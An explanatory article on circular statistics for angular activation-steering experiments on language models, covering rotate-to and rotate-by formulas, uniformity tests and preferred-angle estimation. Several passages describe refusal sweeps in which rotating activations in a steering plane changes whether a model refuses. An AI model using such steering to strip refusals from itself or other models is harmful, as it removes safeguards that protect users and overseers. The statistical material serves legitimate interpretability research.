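# Statistical methods for angular and spherical steering experiments on neural networks

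## Angular steering experiments and the data they produce

Angular steering changes how a language model behaves by rotating vectors inside it. The experimenter picks a plane in the model's internal space, rotates the vectors to a chosen angle in that plane, lets the model write, and scores the text for a behaviour such as cheerfulness. Repeating this at a series of angles around the circle produces an angle sweep. The response curve is the expected score as a function of the angle, and a plot of the sweep estimates this curve. People mostly want to know where the curve peaks, how precisely the data locate the peak, and whether there is a second one. Answering these statistical questions draws on circular statistics, the branch of statistics for quantities that wrap around, such as compass bearings and clock times, because an angle of 350° is close to 0°.

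### Activations and steering directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer it holds a vector for each token, called the activation, which usually has a few thousand numbers. Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. In *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) say the residual stream is a natural place to intervene because this additive structure passes a change at a middle layer on to all the later ones.

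Activation steering edits these vectors while the model runs and leaves its trained weights alone. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) describes the usual recipe as choosing a concept, computing a vector for it, and adding that vector to the activations at certain layers. The vector normally comes from a difference in means. The experimenter collects N pairs of texts, one of each pair showing the behaviour and the other not, and averages the differences between their activations, a⁺ and a⁻. In the notation of *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026), for a given layer:

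v = (1/N) Σ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻)

Dividing v by its length gives the steering direction. If happy texts had a mean activation of (3, 1) and sad texts a mean of (0, −3), the difference would be (3, 4), its length 5, and the steering direction (0.6, 0.8). In practice, researchers estimate steering directions from small samples. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) used 256 pairs, and Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which 50 to 200 sufficed. Samples of this size are enough to change a model's behaviour, which is a weaker requirement than estimating the direction precisely.

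Simple addition replaces the activation h with h + αd, where d is the steering direction and α is a strength that the experimenter has to tune. This is awkward because activations grow longer from layer to layer, so an α that does nothing at one layer can ruin the text at another. Rotating the activation avoids this problem because angles run from 0° to 360° at every layer. Rotation also makes sense only if direction carries the information, and there is decent evidence that it does. Aparin and Gaintseva trained simple classifiers to recognise concepts in seven language models, using four datasets. Classifiers that saw only an activation's direction did about as well as those that saw the whole vector, while those that saw only its length stayed near chance. Length still mattered for fluency, since letting activations grow modestly longer under strong steering cut perplexity (a measure of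 how improbable a language model finds a text) by a factor of up to 1.8.

### Building the steering plane

Rotating an activation requires a second axis in addition to the steering direction. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) introduced angular steering, and later work has copied its construction. Vu and Nguyen run two contrasting sets of prompts through the model and record the last prompt token's activation after each normalisation step. Each block has two of these steps, which rescale the activation before the block's main computations. Vu and Nguyen then take the difference in means between the two sets at every recording point, which gives two candidate directions per block.

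Vu and Nguyen choose one of the candidate directions by comparing them with cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. They take the candidate with the highest average similarity to the others and scale it to length one to get the first axis, b1. They acknowledge that a direction picked by hand might steer better, but they wanted a rule that runs automatically.

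For the second axis they turn to principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They run it on the candidates from all the recording points and take the first component, u. This generally overlaps with b1, so they subtract the overlap and rescale:

b2 = (u − (u·b1) b1) / |u − (u·b1) b1|

For example, if b1 = (1, 0, 0) and u = (0.6, 0.8, 0), subtracting u's component along b1 leaves (0, 0.8, 0), and scaling that to unit length gives b2 = (0, 1, 0). An angle of 0° is then the direction of b1, and 90° is the direction of b2.

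The first axis comes from a contrast that the experimenter chose, such as happy against sad. The second records how the estimate of that contrast changes from layer to layer, and its far end has no named meaning. A peak at 140° therefore describes one plane in one model, and the same angle in another model's plane need not have a similar meaning. When Vu and Nguyen combined b1 with a random second direction, the arc of angles that produced the behaviour shifted in one of their models, Llama-3.2-3B. They call their choice of plane heuristic. Both axes are also estimated from a finite set of prompts, so their sampling error affects every angle on the plot.

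### Rotating to an angle and rotating by an angle

Let P = b1b1ᵀ + b2b2ᵀ be the matrix that projects a vector onto the plane, so that Ph is the part of the activation inside the plane and h − Ph the part outside it. Vu and Nguyen give formulas for two different operations. Rotate-to moves every activation to the same in-plane angle θ:

h′ = h − Ph + |Ph| (cos θ b1 + sin θ b2)

It discards the direction of the in-plane part, keeps its length, and lays that length down again at angle θ. Rotate-by turns each activation through the same angle φ from wherever it was:

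h′ = (I − P + B R(φ) Bᵀ) h

Here I is the identity matrix, B is the matrix with columns b1 and b2, and R(φ) is the two-dimensional rotation matrix with rows (cos φ, −sin φ) and (sin φ, cos φ).

Take a model with three-dimensional activations, with b1 and b2 along the first two coordinates, and an activation h = (3, 4, 12). Its in-plane part is (3, 4), which has length 5 and sits at about 53°. Rotate-to 90° places that length along b2 and gives (0, 5, 12). Rotate-by 90° swaps the in-plane coordinates and changes one sign, which gives (−4, 3, 12), at 143°. A second activation, (4, −3, 12), starts at 323° and fares differently again:

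| Activation before | In-plane angle before | After rotate-to 90° | After rotate-by 90° |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4, 12) | 53° | (0, 5, 12), at 90° | (−4, 3, 12), at 143° |
| (4, −3, 12) | 323° | (0, 5, 12), at 90° | (3, 4, 12), at 53° |

Rotate-to makes the two activations identical. Rotate-by keeps them 90° apart and moves the second to where the first began. "Steered at 90°" therefore refers to the final angle in a rotate-to experiment, but to the change in angle in a rotate-by experiment.

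A rotate-by sweep includes the unsteered model at 0°, where the rotation does nothing. A rotate-to sweep doesn't include it, because rotating to 0° moves every activation onto b1, so an experimenter has to measure the unsteered model separately and draw it as a reference line. Rotating to θ twice has the same effect as doing it once, but rotating by φ twice is a turn of 2φ, so rotate-by edits to the residual stream at several layers can accumulate.

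Some published plots show rotate-by and rotate-to methods on the same axis. *Selective Steering* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) applies rotate-by, and only at layers where the average activations of the two prompt sets have opposite signs along the steering direction. It plots the perplexity of the resulting text on the same 0–360° axis as that of two rotate-to methods. The plot can still show which method stays fluent at every angle, but comparing rotate-by with rotate-to at a single angle compares different treatments. Methods that don't rotate within a fixed plane differ in the same way. Of those that Aparin and Gaintseva compare, some bring every token to one target angle with the steering direction, while another moves each token by a fixed angle, so the result depends on where the token started.

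For their refusal sweeps, Vu and Nguyen used an adaptive form of rotate-to, which rotates an activation only if its component along b1 is positive. In the example above, it would rotate both starting activations but leave (−4, 3, 12) unchanged. At a given θ, adaptive steering therefore treats only some tokens, and the share it treats can change with θ because steering at one layer changes the input to the next.

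### Both operations preserve length

Let c = (b1·h, b2·h) be the in-plane coordinates of h, so that |c| = |Ph|. The parts of h inside and outside the plane are perpendicular, so Pythagoras applies:

Rotate-to: |h′|² = |h − Ph|² + |Ph|² (cos² θ + sin² θ) = |h − Ph|² + |Ph|² = |h|²

Rotate-by: |h′|² = |h − Ph|² + |R(φ)c|² = |h − Ph|² + |c|² = |h|²

Every vector in the table has length 13, as these lines require. The adaptive form also preserves length because it returns either the rotated activation or the original.

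Rotate-to preserves length, but Dang and Ngo state the opposite as a formal proposition and make it a main argument for their own method. Their proof sets θ = 0 and correctly shows that the output differs from h unless the in-plane part of h already points along b1. They then conclude that the two lengths differ, which does not follow. For example, rotate-to 0° turns (3, 4, 12) into (5, 0, 12), a different vector of the same length. The proof assumes that steering with θ = 0 should change nothing. That is true of rotate-by, but rotate-to is meant to move the in-plane part of h to the angle θ. Their other proof, that rotate-by preserves length, is sound.

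Dang and Ngo attribute the incoherent text that rotate-to methods produced in small models to norm distortion, and they report that their own method gets much worse without the rotation-matrix formula. The deterioration may be real, but norm distortion cannot explain it in exact arithmetic. A more likely cause is that rotate-to gives every token the same in-plane angle, which erases whatever that angle had encoded. Rounding error, or axes that are not quite perpendicular, could still change the norm in a particular implementation, and comparing |h′| with |h| would show whether this happened.

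### What a sweep records

Vu and Nguyen test 36 angles, spaced 10° apart around the circle. In their emotion experiment, they build one plane for happiness against sadness and another for anger against calm. The steered model answers instructions from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday requests, and a second language model rates the emotion of each answer. On the happiness plane, the score is low at 0°, rises until about 140°, and is low again from 310°. In their main experiment, on refusal, a response scores 1 if it contains a stock refusal phrase and 0 otherwise. The evaluation set has 104 prompts, so a sweep with one response per prompt and angle yields 3,744 binary scores for each model.

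The raw data form a table with one row per response, listing the prompt, the angle and the score. Experimenters reuse the same prompts at every angle, so the rows are not independent. The plotted curve shows the average score at each angle.

### Averages and spreads of angles

Ordinary arithmetic fails on angles because the zero point is arbitrary. *Directional Statistics on Circles and Spheres* (Kulkarni, 2026) gives the example of a ship that records headings of 1° and 359°. Both are almost due north, but their arithmetic mean is 180°, due south. Its other example uses 24 hourly wind directions from JFK Airport on a day in January 2013. Their arithmetic mean is 232.5° if north is written as 360° and 82.5° if it is written as 0°.

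The remedy is to treat each angle θᵢ as an arrow of length one, with coordinates (cos θᵢ, sin θᵢ), and to average the arrows:

C = (1/n) Σ cos θᵢ,  S = (1/n) Σ sin θᵢ

The mean direction is the angle of the average arrow (C, S). Software computes it as atan2(S, C), a version of the inverse tangent that uses the signs of both coordinates to find the right quadrant. For 1° and 359°, the sines cancel and the mean direction is 0°. For the JFK winds, it is 6.3°, whether north is written as 0° or 360°. For 0° and 180°, the arrows cancel and no mean direction exists, so Kulkarni warns that software should not report one.

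The length of the average arrow is the mean resultant length:

R̄ = √(C² + S²)

R̄, the length of the average arrow, is 1 when all the angles coincide and 0 when the arrows cancel. The angles 0° and 90° have the average arrow (½, ½), so their mean direction is 45° and R̄ is 0.71. The JFK winds have R̄ = 0.94. *One Direction?* (Cremers and Klugkist, 2018), a tutorial for psychologists, describes the calculation as laying the arrows end to end. The line from start to finish gives the mean direction, and its length divided by the number of arrows is R̄. The tutorial's example comes from an experiment in which people watched a moving hand while researchers measured, as an angle, how far out of step with it their own hand movements were. Among the 14 people told to watch the hand, the mean direction was 49.55° and R̄ was 0.77. Among the 14 whose task had nothing to do with the hand, the mean direction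 was 31.94° and R̄ was 0.56, so their angles were more scattered. Two tight clusters on opposite sides of the circle can also bring R̄ close to zero, so a low R̄ does not always mean that the angles are scattered.

These summaries already help with the two kinds of rotation. Suppose, as a simplification, that a token's contribution to the score depends only on its final in-plane angle, through the curve m + A cos(θ − θ₀). A rotate-to sweep traces that curve and peaks at θ₀. A rotate-by sweep averages copies of it, each shifted by a token's starting angle, and the average works out as

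m + A R̄ cos(φ + ᾱ − θ₀)

where ᾱ and R̄ are the mean direction and mean resultant length of the starting angles. The peak moves to θ₀ − ᾱ and the height of the wave shrinks by the factor R̄. For the two activations in the table, ᾱ is 8° and R̄ is 0.71, so a rotate-to peak at 90° would turn up at 82° in a rotate-by sweep, with 71% of the amplitude. Real text depends on many tokens and layers at once, so nobody should convert published angles this way. It does show that the two sweeps can disagree about both the place and the size of an effect when the underlying behaviour is the same.

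Circular statistics has its own counterpart of the normal distribution. The von Mises distribution has the density

f(θ) = exp(κ cos(θ − μ)) / (2π I₀(κ))

where μ is the mean direction, κ ≥ 0 is the concentration, and I₀(κ), a modified Bessel function, makes the total probability equal one. At κ = 0 every angle is equally likely. At κ = 2 the density at μ is e⁴, or about 55, times the density on the opposite side, and the distribution's mean resultant length is 0.70. For large κ the peak looks like a normal curve with variance 1/κ in radians, so κ = 25 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 11°. If a sample does come from this distribution, its mean direction is also the maximum-likelihood estimate of μ, that is, the value under which the observed angles are most probable. The von Mises–Fisher distribution extends the idea to unit vectors x in any number of dimensions, with a density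 proportional to exp(κ μᵀx), where μ is now a unit vector too.

Some directions have no front and back. A fibre that runs north–south lies at 0° and at 180° equally, and statisticians call such data axial. The usual method is to double the angles, find the mean direction, and halve it:

axis = ½ atan2(Σ sin 2θᵢ, Σ cos 2θᵢ)

Kulkarni works through the orientations 10°, 190°, 12°, 192°, 8° and 188°. Unit vectors at these angles sum to zero. Doubling the angles and removing full turns gives 20°, 20°, 24°, 24°, 16° and 16°. Their mean is 20°, and halving it gives an axis at 10°.

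Axial data also occur in the steering plane, because a principal component has no inherent sign and software may return either u or −u. The order of subtraction, happy minus sad, fixes the sign of b1, but the sign of b2 is arbitrary because b2 comes from a principal component. Flipping b2 reflects the whole sweep, replacing θ with 360° − θ, so a plateau from 140° to 180° moves to between 180° and 220°. Two laboratories could therefore run the same code on the same model and publish mirror-image curves. Analysts have to fix the sign of b2 by some rule before averaging preferred angles over models or repeated runs.

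### Set angles and observed angles

Mean directions and von Mises distributions describe samples in which the angle is the outcome. In the hand-movement study, for example, the researchers chose the people and the instructions, then measured the angles. In a sweep, however, the experimenter chooses the angles, and the behaviour is the random quantity.

Textbooks mark the difference by asking which variable is circular. As *Circular interval-valued regression with application to wind direction* (2026) sets out the terms, a circular-linear model has an angle as its response and ordinary numbers as predictors, and a linear-circular model has them the other way round. The names are easy to confuse, and the equations are clearer. For an observed angle Φ with predictor x, *Nonparametric tests for circular regression* (2019) uses

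Φ = (m(x) + ε) mod 2π

where m(x) is the typical angle for that x and the error ε is itself a random angle. For a set angle θ with a numerical score Y, the basic model in *Evaluation of Circular Logistic Regression Models with Asymmetric Link Functions* (2026) is

E[Y | θ] = β₀ + A cos(θ − θ₀) = β₀ + β₁ cos θ + β₂ sin θ

The second form is an ordinary linear regression on two predictors, cos θ and sin θ. For yes-or-no scores such as refusal, the same expression goes through a link function that keeps the predicted rate between 0 and 1. Neither model includes a distribution for θ, because θ is not random.

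One steering project can produce both observed and set angles. The in-plane angles of unsteered activations are observed, and so are the angles of the candidate directions from different layers, which Vu and Nguyen plot on their steering plane. The 36 angles in the same paper's sweep are set. Their mean resultant length is exactly zero because the experimenters spaced them evenly, so it would be zero even if steering had no effect on the model.

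## Tests for samples of directions, and why they fail on angle sweeps

Circular statistics has a standard family of tests for whether a sample of angles favours any direction. Their null hypothesis is that every angle is equally likely (uniformity). These tests suit some steering data, but they give badly wrong results when applied to the successes in an angle sweep.

### Which steering data qualify

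A test of uniformity needs angles that are results of the experiment and independent of one another. If an experimenter sweeps the angle for each of 50 prompts and records each prompt's preferred angle, the one that produced the most cheerful answer, the 50 recorded angles meet both conditions as long as the prompts are not variants of one another.

The in-plane angles of unsteered activations also count as a sample of directions if the experimenter takes one activation per text. Tokens from the same text share its topic and tone, so 1,000 tokens from ten texts may carry little more information than ten independent observations. The texts should also differ from the prompts used to construct the steering plane, because activations from those prompts tend to cluster around certain angles in it.

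Angles from successive layers are not independent, because the layers share one residual stream. Vu and Nguyen found that candidate directions from the layers where refusal is strong are very similar, and that the candidates drift smoothly across the steering plane from layer to layer. Both axes of the plane come from those same candidates, so we should expect the candidates to cluster there. Kulkarni cautions that consecutive hourly wind readings at JFK may also depend on each other, so the article uses them only to illustrate the calculation.

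### The Rayleigh test

The most common test of uniformity is Lord Rayleigh's, from 1880. It takes n angles, computes their mean resultant length R̄, and uses the statistic nR̄². If the angles are uniform, each cosine and each sine has mean 0 and variance ½. Their averages C and S then behave, for all but small n, like independent normal variables with variance 1/(2n). It follows that 2nR̄² has a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. The statistic nR̄² therefore averages 1, and the chance that it exceeds the observed value is

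p ≈ exp(−nR̄²)

The Rayleigh test rejects uniformity at the 5% level when nR̄² is above 3.0. Twenty preferred angles with R̄ = 0.4 give nR̄² = 3.2 and p = 0.04. With 104 angles, the test rejects uniformity when R̄ is just over 0.17. For small samples, *A general maximal projection approach to uniformity testing on the hypersphere* (Borodavka and Ebner, 2023) replaces 2nR̄² with (1 − 1/(2n))·2nR̄² + nR̄⁴/2.

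Rejection means only that the angles are not uniform. Determining how many modes (peaks) their distribution has requires a separate test.

Landler, Ruxton and Malkemper (2018), in *Circular data in biology*, compared the common tests on simulated samples. When the angles formed a single cluster, no alternative did substantially better than the Rayleigh test unless the researcher could name the expected direction in advance. In that case the V-test, a variant of the Rayleigh test, generally had 5–10% more power (the probability of rejecting uniformity when it is false). An experimenter who predicts before a steering sweep that prompts will peak at 0°, the direction of b1, might use it. But the V-test also gave significant results when the true centre was 45° from the prediction, so Landler and colleagues want a confidence interval for the mean direction alongside every V-test.

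### Two opposite clusters

The Rayleigh test can miss two equal clusters on opposite sides of the circle because it depends entirely on R̄. Landler, Ruxton and Malkemper (2020), in *Grouped circular data in biology*, give an example with the bearings of 13 released homing pigeons: 20°, 135°, 145°, 165°, 170°, 200°, 300°, 325°, 335°, 350°, 350°, 350° and 355°. Most of the birds flew roughly north or south. The 13 unit vectors sum to a vector of length 2.8, so R̄ is 0.22 and nR̄² is 0.60. The p-value is about 0.55, so the test does not reject uniformity.

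Angle doubling, the method for axial data, fixes this. Doubling the bearings and removing full turns makes the southern birds' angles line up with the northern ones. R̄ rises to 0.73, nR̄² rises to 7.0, and p falls below 0.001. Halving the mean direction gives an axis running from 163° to 343°. This is only an illustration, because the choice to double was made after looking at the data. Landler and colleagues warn that the false-positive rate goes up unless the number of clusters is fixed beforehand.

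Steering data can easily form two roughly opposite clusters. Vu and Nguyen found that activations from their two contrasting prompt sets point in opposite directions along each layer's candidate direction. A mixed sample of happy and sad texts could also form such clusters in the plane, and a Rayleigh test might then fail to detect any structure.

Borodavka and Ebner measured how often several tests reject uniformity at the 5% level in samples of 100 angles. One of their own tests averages squared projections, which on the circle is equivalent to the Rayleigh test on doubled angles, so their results show what doubling gains and loses:

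| Distribution of the angles | Rayleigh | Rayleigh, doubled angles | Watson U² | Kuiper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 5% | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| One cluster, κ = 0.5 | 89% | 6% | 88% | 84% |
| Two equal opposite clusters, both κ = 1 | 5% | 26% | 7% | 8% |
| Two equal opposite clusters, κ = 1 and κ = 4 | 73% | 100% | 96% | 97% |
| Three evenly spaced clusters | 5% | 6% | 69% | 75% |

Doubling the angles helps a test detect two opposite clusters, but removes nearly all of its power to detect a weak single cluster. This makes it a poor default for an experimenter who doesn't know which pattern to expect.

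The same problem arises with whole vectors. Each pair of texts used to build a steering direction gives one difference vector, and scaling these vectors to length one produces a sample of points on a high-dimensional sphere. According to *Detecting non-uniform patterns on high-dimensional hyperspheres* (2025), the Rayleigh test is optimal there if the vectors follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which has a single cluster. If they instead gather around both ends of an axis in a Watson distribution, the standard axial model, the Rayleigh test has no power, however strong the pattern. The Bingham test, which uses the average products of the vectors' coordinates, is optimal for the axial case but weaker for a single cluster. The Rayleigh test therefore suits difference vectors, whose sign is meaningful, while the Bingham test suits principal components, whose sign is arbitrary.

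### Tests that do not assume one cluster

Several tests check for any departure from uniformity. The Kuiper and Watson U² tests plot the cumulative share of the sample against the angle and compare it with the straight line expected under uniformity. Kuiper's statistic adds the largest gap above the line to the largest gap below it, while Watson's subtracts the average gap from each gap and sums the squares. Neither depends on which direction is labelled 0°. For a sample of n angles, the Rao spacing test compares the arcs between neighbouring angles with 360°/n, the length each would have if the angles were evenly spaced.

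The Hermans–Rasson test works on pairs. Let d be the shortest angle, in radians, between angles i and j. The statistic is

V = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ [π/2 − d + 2.895 (2/π − |sin d|)]

The π/2 − d term is large when angles cluster on one side of the circle. The sine term is large when angles lie along one axis, at either end. A coincident pair contributes 3.41 to the sum, a pair 90° apart contributes −1.05, and an opposite pair contributes 0.27, so two opposite clusters still produce a high total. The p-value is (Q + 1)/10,000, where Q is the number of samples, out of 9,999 simulated uniform samples of the same size, whose V is at least as large as the observed one.

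On the pigeon bearings, the Kuiper test gave p = 0.16, Watson's 0.14, Rao's 0.07 and Hermans–Rasson 0.004. The tests ranked similarly in the 2018 simulations by Landler and colleagues. For two opposite clusters and 25 angles, the Rayleigh test on doubled angles had the most power, Hermans–Rasson had almost as much, Rao had somewhat less, and Kuiper and Watson had less still. When the clusters were 90° apart, every test did well, including the ordinary Rayleigh test.

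*The Hermans–Rasson test as a powerful alternative to the Rayleigh test* (Landler, Ruxton and Malkemper, 2019) recommends the Hermans–Rasson test for routine use, although the same researchers had recommended the Rayleigh test for single clusters in 2018. It found that Hermans–Rasson has only slightly less power than Rayleigh against a single cluster, with a noticeable difference only at about ten angles. The new recommendation makes sense for preferred angles from a set of prompts, because experimenters rarely know in advance that the prompts will agree on one side of the circle. Even 60 angles were usually too few to detect three or four evenly spaced clusters reliably. Only a test by Pycke had useful power, and only against three very tight clusters.

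### Angles on a 10° grid

If an experimenter picks each prompt's best angle from a 36-point sweep, the sampled angles can take only 36 values. Most tests of uniformity assume continuous angles, which almost never coincide, so repeated values count as evidence of clustering.

Landler and colleagues simulated this grid by rounding uniform angles to the nearest 10°. The Rao test's false-positive rate was about twice the nominal 5% for samples of 25 angles and more than 50% for samples of 50. The rates for the Watson, Kuiper and Hermans–Rasson tests also rose with sample size, though less steeply. The Rayleigh test's rate stayed at 5% throughout.

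Their remedy is to add a small random shift to every angle, which breaks the ties, and to compute the p-value from simulated samples on the same grid with the same kind of shift. This restored the 5% false-positive rate with little loss of power. They drew the shifts from a von Mises distribution with κ = 1,000, but by their own rule, almost all shifts should be under 1° for data on a 10° grid. At κ = 1,000 the standard deviation is 1.8°, and meeting the rule would require a κ of about 13,000. The larger shifts seem to have done no harm, since they rarely move an angle halfway to the next grid point.

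### Comparing two groups

To test whether prompts about work and prompts about family have different preferred angles, an experimenter has to use the same steering plane for both groups' sweeps.

Landler, Ruxton and Malkemper (2021), in *Advice on comparing two independent samples of circular data in biology*, simulated 18 tests for comparing two samples of directions, and only eight reliably kept their false-positive rate near 5%. The Watson–Williams test, often used to compare mean directions, did not, and neither did the two-sample Kuiper test. They recommend either the two-sample version of Watson's U² or a multivariate analysis of variance (MANOVA), which treats the cosine and sine of each angle as two ordinary outcomes. MANOVA was often more powerful in small samples, and it can include other variables such as prompt length. For axial data, they advise doubling the angles in both groups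 first.

A newer method, the angular randomisation test, adds up the shortest angular distances from every member of one group to every member of the other. It then shuffles the group labels many times and counts how often the total is larger. Ruxton, Malkemper and Landler (2023), in *Evaluating the power of a recent method for comparing two circular distributions*, found it generally more powerful than Watson's U² when one group was a shifted copy of the other. It had almost no power on axial data, because the distances from any angle to the two ends of an axis add up to 180°, which makes the average distance to a balanced axial group 90° wherever the axis lies. It also did very poorly when a tightly clustered group of 10 was compared with a scattered group of 50.

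These methods assume that the two groups are independent, which they are not when the same prompts are run through two versions of a steering method. The natural approach is then to treat the differences between each prompt's two preferred angles as a single sample of directions. A confidence interval is better than a test of uniformity for checking whether the mean direction of these differences is 0°.

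### Counting successes as observed angles

An analyst can misapply the Rayleigh test to a sweep with yes-or-no scores by listing the angle of every successful response and treating the list as a sample of directions. The sample then looks large. If half the responses succeed in a sweep as big as Vu and Nguyen's, with 104 prompts and 36 angles, the list has 1,872 entries, and an R̄ of just over 0.04 would be significant.

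Suppose each prompt gets a cheerful answer at 18 adjacent angles out of 36, and the position of this arc varies randomly from prompt to prompt. The expected success rate is then 50% at every angle, so a valid test for a shared preferred angle at the 5% level should reject in 5% of such experiments.

If a prompt succeeds at k consecutive angles spaced δ apart, the unit vectors at those angles sum to a vector of length sin(kδ/2)/sin(δ/2) that points to the middle of the arc. For k = 18 and δ = 10°, the length is sin 90°/sin 5° = 11.5. Its square is 131.6, whereas the squared length for 18 independent uniform angles would average 18.

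With N prompts, the arcs point in random directions, so the squared length of the grand total averages 131.6N. The list has n = 18N entries. Since nR̄² is the squared length of the total divided by n, its average is

131.6N / 18N = 7.3

Under the Rayleigh test's null hypothesis, the statistic has a mean of 1. In these experiments, with more than a handful of prompts, it still follows an exponential distribution, but with a mean of 7.3. The chance of exceeding the 5% threshold of 3.0 is exp(−3.0/7.3), or about 66%. In 39% of these experiments, the analyst would report p < 0.001.

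N cancels out of the calculation, so adding prompts doesn't help. Measuring more angles makes things worse, because each arc then supplies more entries that carry the same information. The same arithmetic covers other sweeps in which no angle is better overall:

| Sweep | Average nR̄² | Rejections at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 36 angles, successes on 18 adjacent angles | 7.3 | 66% |
| 72 angles, successes on 36 adjacent angles | 14.6 | 81% |
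| 36 angles, successes on 30 adjacent angles, counting successes | 1.1 | 7% |
| The same sweep, counting failures | 5.5 | 58% |
| 36 angles, every response an independent coin toss | 0.5 | 0.25% |

The third and fourth rows describe the same data. All 36 unit vectors sum to zero, so the vector sum of the failures is exactly as long as that of the successes and points the opposite way. The statistic is five times as large for the failures because there are only a fifth as many of them. The p-value thus depends on whether the analyst counts cheerful answers or the rest. In the last row, the test errs in the other direction and almost never rejects, because each prompt is run at every angle exactly once and the successes are spread more evenly than random angles would be.

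Uneven grids cause a separate problem. Suppose the experimenter adds 18 angles at 1° steps around 140° to examine a suspected peak. Even if every angle has the same success rate, the listed successes will have an R̄ of about 0.33 because more of the tests were near 140°.

Switching to the Hermans–Rasson test or breaking ties does not help, because both still treat every entry as an independent draw from the circle. A valid test must treat each prompt as one observation. In the 18-angle example, the pooled statistic is exactly 7.3 times the Rayleigh statistic for the N arc midpoints, one per prompt.

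## Estimating the preferred angle from a sweep

Analyzing an angle sweep is a regression problem. We estimate the response curve m(θ) = E[Y | θ], which must return to its starting value after 360°. Most methods for finding a preferred angle come from two older fields with data of the same form, neuroscience and chronobiology. Neuroscientists show an animal bars moving in set directions and plot a neuron's firing rate against the direction, which gives a tuning curve. Chronobiologists measure temperature or blood pressure around the clock and plot it against the time of day.

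### Three definitions of the preferred angle

Before choosing an estimator, the analyst has to decide what it should estimate. "Preferred angle" can mean any of the following:

- The highest point is the angle at which m(θ) is largest.
- The first-harmonic phase is the peak of the cosine wave, with one cycle per 360°, that best fits the whole curve. It equals atan2(b, a), where a and b are the averages of m(θ) cos θ and m(θ) sin θ around the circle.
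- The arc midpoint is the middle of the arc on which m(θ) stays above a chosen threshold.

If the curve has one peak and is symmetric about it, all three agree. To see how they come apart, take a behaviour whose success rate is

m(θ) = 0.5 + 0.3 cos θ + 0.15 sin 2θ

The slope is −0.3 sin θ + 0.3 cos 2θ, which is zero when cos 2θ = sin θ. Since cos 2θ = 1 − 2 sin² θ, sin θ must be ½ or −1, so θ is 30°, 150° or 270°. The rate is 0.89 at 30° and 0.11 at 150°, and at 270° the curve only flattens out briefly at 0.5. The rate therefore peaks at 30°, while the first harmonic, 0.3 cos θ, has a phase of 0°.

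The arc midpoint depends on the threshold. The curve can also be written as 0.5 + 0.3 cos θ (1 + sin θ), which is above 0.5 exactly when cos θ is positive. With a threshold of 0.5, the arc therefore runs from −90° to 90° and its midpoint is 0°. With a threshold of 0.7, the arc runs from about −17.5° to 70° and its midpoint is 26°. With a threshold of 0.8, the midpoint is 29°.

The second harmonic in this example is half the size of the first. If it were only a tenth the size of the first, with the same phase, it would still move the highest point by 11°, a full step on the grid that Vu and Nguyen used. Large second harmonics occur in real data. *Detecting Intraocular Pressure Harmonic Frequencies in Glaucoma* reports median amplitudes of 1.75 mm Hg for the 24-hour rhythm in eye pressure and 1.56 mm Hg for the 12-hour rhythm, each among the recordings in which that rhythm could be measured.

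Chronobiologists use the word "acrophase" for more than one of these targets, and steering researchers could easily become inconsistent in the same way. *Cosinor-based rhythmometry* (Cornelissen, 2014) uses it for the phase of a fitted cosine. *Telemonitored Human Circadian Temperature Dynamics During Daily Routine* fits a 24-hour and a 12-hour wave and uses it for the time when their sum is highest. *Circadian Rhythms of Body Temperature and Locomotor Activity in Spontaneously Hypertensive Rats* defines it as the first peak of the cycle for fits with several waves.

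The right target depends on the use. Someone who wants the most cheerful output needs the highest point on the curve. The first-harmonic phase is the steadiest summary for comparing models, but using it to pick an operating angle requires checking the curve first. The arc midpoint suits behaviours with a plateau, because it stays far from both edges. Vu and Nguyen describe their refusal results as a strong arc and a weak arc on opposite sides of the circle, each most pronounced near its centre.

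### The best grid angle

The simplest estimator is the angle with the highest average score. It assumes nothing about the shape of the curve, but it can only return a tested angle. With 45° steps, it would return 45° for the example curve even without noise. Mazurek, Kager and Van Hooser (2014), in *Robust quantification of orientation selectivity and direction selectivity*, call this the key flaw of traditional measures of neural tuning, since the true peak probably lies between the sampled values.

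A fine grid reduces this error but makes it more likely that noise will give a neighbouring angle the highest average. On a 10° grid, the example curve is 0.890 at 30° and 0.878 at 20°. With 104 independent responses per angle, each average has a standard error of about 0.03, so 20° would have a higher average than 30° in more than a third of repeated sweeps. The highest average also tends to overstate the true rate at its angle. The method discards most of the data, because it uses the other 35 averages only to check that they are lower than the highest one.

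### The vector sum

The vector sum uses every angle. It draws an arrow at each tested angle θₖ, with a length equal to the average score Yₖ there, and adds the arrows:

V = (Σ Yₖ cos θₖ, Σ Yₖ sin θₖ)

The direction of V is the estimated angle. The length of V divided by Σ Yₖ is a selectivity index, L, which is 0 for a flat curve and 1 if the behaviour occurs at a single angle. This method is still standard in neuroscience. *Natural motion statistics unify direction computations* uses it to find each cell's preferred direction from 12 directions.

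On an even grid, the vector sum is a cosine regression in disguise. Let K be the number of angles, with K at least 3. Then Σ cos θₖ, Σ sin θₖ and Σ cos θₖ sin θₖ are all zero, while Σ cos² θₖ and Σ sin² θₖ both equal K/2. The least-squares fit of β₀ + β₁ cos θ + β₂ sin θ therefore splits into three separate averages:

β₀ = (1/K) Σ Yₖ,  β₁ = (2/K) Σ Yₖ cos θₖ,  β₂ = (2/K) Σ Yₖ sin θₖ

So V = (K/2)(β₁, β₂), and its direction is atan2(β₂, β₁), the phase of the fitted first harmonic. If A is the amplitude of that harmonic and m is the mean score, the length of V is KA/2 and the scores sum to Km. Dividing gives

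L = A / (2m)

The index thus depends on both the size of the steering effect and the baseline. If two models' success rates both swing by 0.2 either side of their means, L is 0.33 for the model with a mean of 0.3 and 0.14 for the model with a mean of 0.7. For ratings, L also depends on where the scale starts, which is arbitrary. A mean of 3 and an amplitude of 1 on a scale from 1 to 5 give L = 0.17, and relabelling the scale 0 to 4 raises this to 0.25. With yes-or-no scores, L is the mean resultant length of the pooled list of successful angles.

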